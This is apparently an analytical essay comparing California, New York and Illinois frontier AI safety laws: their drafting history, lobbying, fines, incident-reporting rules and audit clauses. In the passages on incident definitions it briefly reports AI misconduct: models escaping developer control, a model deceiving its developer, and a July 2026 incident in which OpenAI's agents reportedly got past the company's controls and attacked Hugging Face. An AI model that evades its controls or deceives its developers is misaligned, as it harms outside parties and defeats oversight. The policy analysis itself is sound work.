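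Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Eight business groups were on record as opposing the bill in September 2025, including the state chamber of commerce and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected to a test based on $100 million of computing costs and asked for one based on what models can do. The final law instead uses annual revenue to identify the largest developers. It is unclear which letters or meetings led to which cuts.

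Advocates influenced the text too. The Senate analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. When a bill fails and the same groups help to write the next one, wording can carry over from the first bill to the second without anyone in the legislature deciding to copy it.

### How New York copied California twice

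New York borrowed from SB 1047 before California had any frontier law. The first draft of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dates from March 2025. The draft's list of safety incidents follows SB 1047's almost word for word, from a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" to the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The draft also has SB 1047's audit clause, ban on unsafe releases and 72-hour deadline.

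Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), citing Bores's original memo, reports that he wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators removed the third-party review and the whistleblower section before they voted. Bores said New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in that section.

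The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not require an audit. It only required developers to review their own protocols once a year. Cooley's report that Governor Kathy Hochul's 2026 amendment removed the audit therefore can't be right, though the amendment did remove the ban on unsafe releases.

Hochul opened negotiations late in 2025 with her near-verbatim copy of SB 53. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the legislators' bill if they refused. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the talks seemed to reach a stalemate, with the governor treating her draft as her best offer and the legislators unable to accept a bill that weak.

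The sponsors won several changes before Governor Hochul signed New York's bill on December 19. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Companies fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Hochul signed the amendment containing the agreed text on March 27, 2026.

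New York's best-known improvement on California's law was the 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors had taken from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law. A database of adopted laws would therefore show New York following California once, in 2025, and omit the first and in some ways more ambitious borrowing.

New York's maximum fines fell at every stage. The first draft capped the fine for a first violation at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, which would be $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion. The version that passed replaced this with $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final law lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. Every company that can be fined under the final law has annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a first violation can't exceed 0.2% of a year's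 revenue.

Hochul's reasons for using California's text are harder to document than the changes. City & State New York describes SB 53 as a law that powerful AI developers had already weakened. Gounardes complained of "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". A political group funded partly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Bores, who was running for Congress. This shows that the industry had the money and a motive to influence the law, but not that a company asked Hochul to use California's text.

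### Four texts compared

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differs from all three of the laws now on the books.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | California SB 53 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing; some smaller models trained on their output | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
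| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
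| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No | No |
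| Whistleblower section | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The move from computing costs to revenue matters most for new companies. Suppose a start-up spends $400 million training a model and earns $50 million a year. The RAISE Act as passed would have applied to it in full. Under the three enacted laws, it must publish a short report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or face the main fines, which apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois both copied this gap.

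The deadlines appear to favor New York's approach, but the final law follows California's definition of an incident. The version that originally passed covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the company's controls, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the final law, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer also counts, except in a test designed to bring out the deception.

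California officials said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It would probably have met the threshold in the RAISE Act as passed, because OpenAI's agents got past the company's controls and attacked an outside company. New York's final law gives companies a fifth of the time California allows to report incidents, but its list of reportable incidents probably leaves this one out. Illinois adopted the same list.

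### How Illinois assembled its law

Illinois took some parts of its act from California and others from New York. It used California's weaker wording for the safety framework, which requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its risks, although New York had just strengthened that wording. It followed New York on fines and deadlines, and also copied New York's requirement that large developers file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

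The ownership section was probably copied, because the New York and Illinois versions share a mistake that two drafters are unlikely to have made independently. New York's version sets a penalty for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the law defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Illinois's version uses the same undefined term in the corresponding sentence.

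Other parts of the Illinois act look hurried. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is unrelated. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records that a floor amendment replaced the bill's entire text. The Senate passed the bill on May 21, 2026, after three more amendments, and the legislature finished work on it eight days later.

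Sources also give different impressions of when the Illinois act begins. It requires ownership statements from January 1, 2027, and safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028. It sets no later date for incident reports, reports on new models or whistleblower protections, so these start when the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both give that date as January 1, 2027. During 2027, large developers must therefore summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028, and in practice they will use the one they wrote for California.

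Illinois requires an anonymous channel through which employees can raise concerns inside the company. SB 1047 already had such a channel in 2024, with the same monthly updates for the person who complained, and Cooley notes that SB 53 requires one too, though Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with adding it. Illinois's own additions include requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format and to renew their ownership statements every year, instead of every two years as in New York. Like California, Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models.

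Illinois also differs from New York in how it treats future federal law. New York lets a company satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois lets a company satisfy the whole act that way, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### The audit clause

The audit requirement is the best test in these laws of whether states improve the laws they copy. SB 1047, the first draft of RAISE and an early version of SB 53 all included it, but a governor or legislature blocked it each time. Illinois enacted it in 2026.

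The wording shows that drafters copied from earlier bills. Both the first RAISE draft and the Illinois act require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Both also give a new developer 90 days to comply, which SB 1047 did not. Illinois may have used the New York draft or another bill with the same wording, possibly HB 3506, a separate Illinois bill. Its findings closely follow SB 1047's, but they leave out wildfires and add education to the list of AI's benefits. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that policymakers in Illinois and New York were considering yearly third-party audits.

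The California experts' summary calls for third-party evaluations, with legal protection for the evaluators. MultiState reads the experts as recommending audits too, but evaluations differ from compliance audits. An evaluator tests what a model can do, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. A company with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit even if its model is dangerous.

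| Feature of the audit | SB 1047, 2024 | RAISE, first draft | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Must follow state regulations | Must follow best practices | Must have shown competence and have no financial interest in the developer |
| Payment | No special rule | No special rule | Can't depend on the result |
| Findings | Any noncompliance | Any noncompliance | Whether compliance was substantial, and any material deviations |
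| Report available to the attorney general | Unredacted | Unredacted | Redacted |
| Fines for auditors | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Removed before the vote | Enacted |

Illinois made an important improvement to the clause by adding rules on auditors' financial interests and payment. An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, and these rules address the most obvious forms of this problem. But the auditor may overlook deviations it considers immaterial, and state officials have a right to see only the redacted report. The audit also covers only the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, not incident reporting, so an auditor wouldn't have to check whether a company had wrongly decided that an incident wasn't reportable.

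Illinois's audit clause is more likely a safeguard that supporters kept proposing until a legislature accepted it than a response to recent events. By the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators did have some reason to want an audit, because a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and outsiders couldn't settle the dispute. A compliance audit would help settle such disputes. But the clause is older than the dispute, and it is unclear whether anyone in Illinois cited the accusation.

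A government can improve on a law it copies without having learned from that law's results. Illinois restored a provision that California and New York had considered and dropped, but it also copied several weaknesses from their laws. One is the duty to publish a "justification" when a company changes its framework. Zhu found that companies can meet this duty without listing what they changed.

### Who wanted the laws to match?

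In June 2025, before any of the three frontier laws existed, Bommasani and colleagues advised states to work towards harmonization, which they called critical to reducing the burden on developers. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker later signed a bill modelled on California's and New York's. The Daily Herald describes this as part of a push for a state-driven national framework in place of federal rules. Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling.

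The largest developers also wanted matching laws. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month. When Hochul signed New York's law, both companies supported it but also asked for a federal law.

Frontier developers' support for these laws is some evidence that the laws are workable, since the developers have to comply with them, but much weaker evidence that the laws reduce risk. A developer that already publishes a framework has to change little to comply with a law that requires one, and it may prefer that law to a stricter alternative. It may also sincerely want competitors to follow the same practices. Trade associations like TechNet represent many companies that have no frontier models, which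 may be one reason they opposed a bill that a leading developer endorsed.

States also had a defensive reason to match each other's laws. Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. Opponents of state regulation usually complain that it creates a patchwork of different rules, and that complaint is weaker against three nearly identical laws.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would have displaced state frontier laws for three years. The Illinois legislature had already voted, so the draft can't explain the text of SB 315, though it may have given Pritzker another reason to sign. If Congress had passed it that year, it would have displaced state laws into 2029, and Illinois's first audits couldn't have taken place on time. The draft doesn't seem to have become law, since Newsom was still proposing to strengthen SB 53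 in November.

No other state seems to have enacted a full frontier law of this type since Illinois did. Connecticut's SB 5 has some provisions on frontier models, but it is mainly about other subjects.

### Learning, copying or coordination?

New York and Illinois had little chance to learn from the results of California's SB 53. The law hadn't taken effect when Hochul proposed copying it, and it had been in force for only about five months when Illinois voted.

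The adopters' changes don't suggest learning either. New York's sponsors mostly fought for provisions from their own earlier bill. Illinois chose among existing provisions, and its main addition was two years old. They may still have chosen well, since a legislator can reason without another state's data that three days is a better deadline than 15 when a dangerous model might be loose.

Much of the text came from SB 1047, the common source of RAISE's first draft, SB 53 and HB 3506. The laws would therefore have been somewhat alike even if Hochul had signed New York's bill unchanged. But the enacted laws also share parts that SB 1047 lacks, such as the $500 million revenue test. New York took those parts from SB 53, and Illinois took them from SB 53, New York's law or both.

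Federal pressure is a poor explanation for the similarity. President Trump's December 2025 order opposed state AI laws, yet Hochul signed one that same month. The order might have made copying an existing law look safer than writing a stricter one, but her reported draft was no weaker than California's existing law.

The remaining explanation is deliberate coordination, which Braun and Gilardi call cooperative interdependence. The governor has a reason to copy that she could defend in public, and it gets stronger as more states join. This kind of copying isn't blind, but it also isn't learning about the policy's effects on safety.

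Coordination explains why New York adopted California's structure and definitions so closely. It also fits the remaining differences, because states can go further and still keep most of the benefit of matching. A company can meet both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one by reporting to both states within 72 hours, so the shorter deadline adds little confusion. The Illinois audit adds a cost but doesn't require a second framework.

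California's text was also weaker than New York's, so a governor who wanted uniformity and a governor who wanted to please AI companies would both have removed New York's release ban and cut its fines. Only the few provisions where these aims conflict can help distinguish the two motives. The amendment lowered the harm threshold from 100 people to just over 50, which matched California and made that part of the law slightly broader. This suggests that uniformity was a real motive. New York's continued lack of a whistleblower section is evidence against it, because California has one and copying it would have placed almost no burden on developers.

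Hochul probably wanted both to coordinate with other states and to accommodate companies, and the same draft did both. She praised uniformity in public, and companies stood to gain from the weaker text. The evidence for coordination is better in Illinois, where legislators matched the other laws but added an audit that neither California nor New York required.

There is less evidence that the states coordinated with one another. New York adjusted its text to match California's, and Illinois then matched both, but each could have done this just by reading published laws. It is unclear whether the sponsors or governors' offices negotiated a common text.

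California's planned amendments to SB 53 will provide a better test. If New York and Illinois value a common standard, they should follow when California widens its incident reporting, even though their laws will be new. New York could act quickly, because its new office can add some reporting requirements without another vote. If both states keep the old definition after California replaces it, they will have a rule that no longer matches California's and that its drafters found too narrow.
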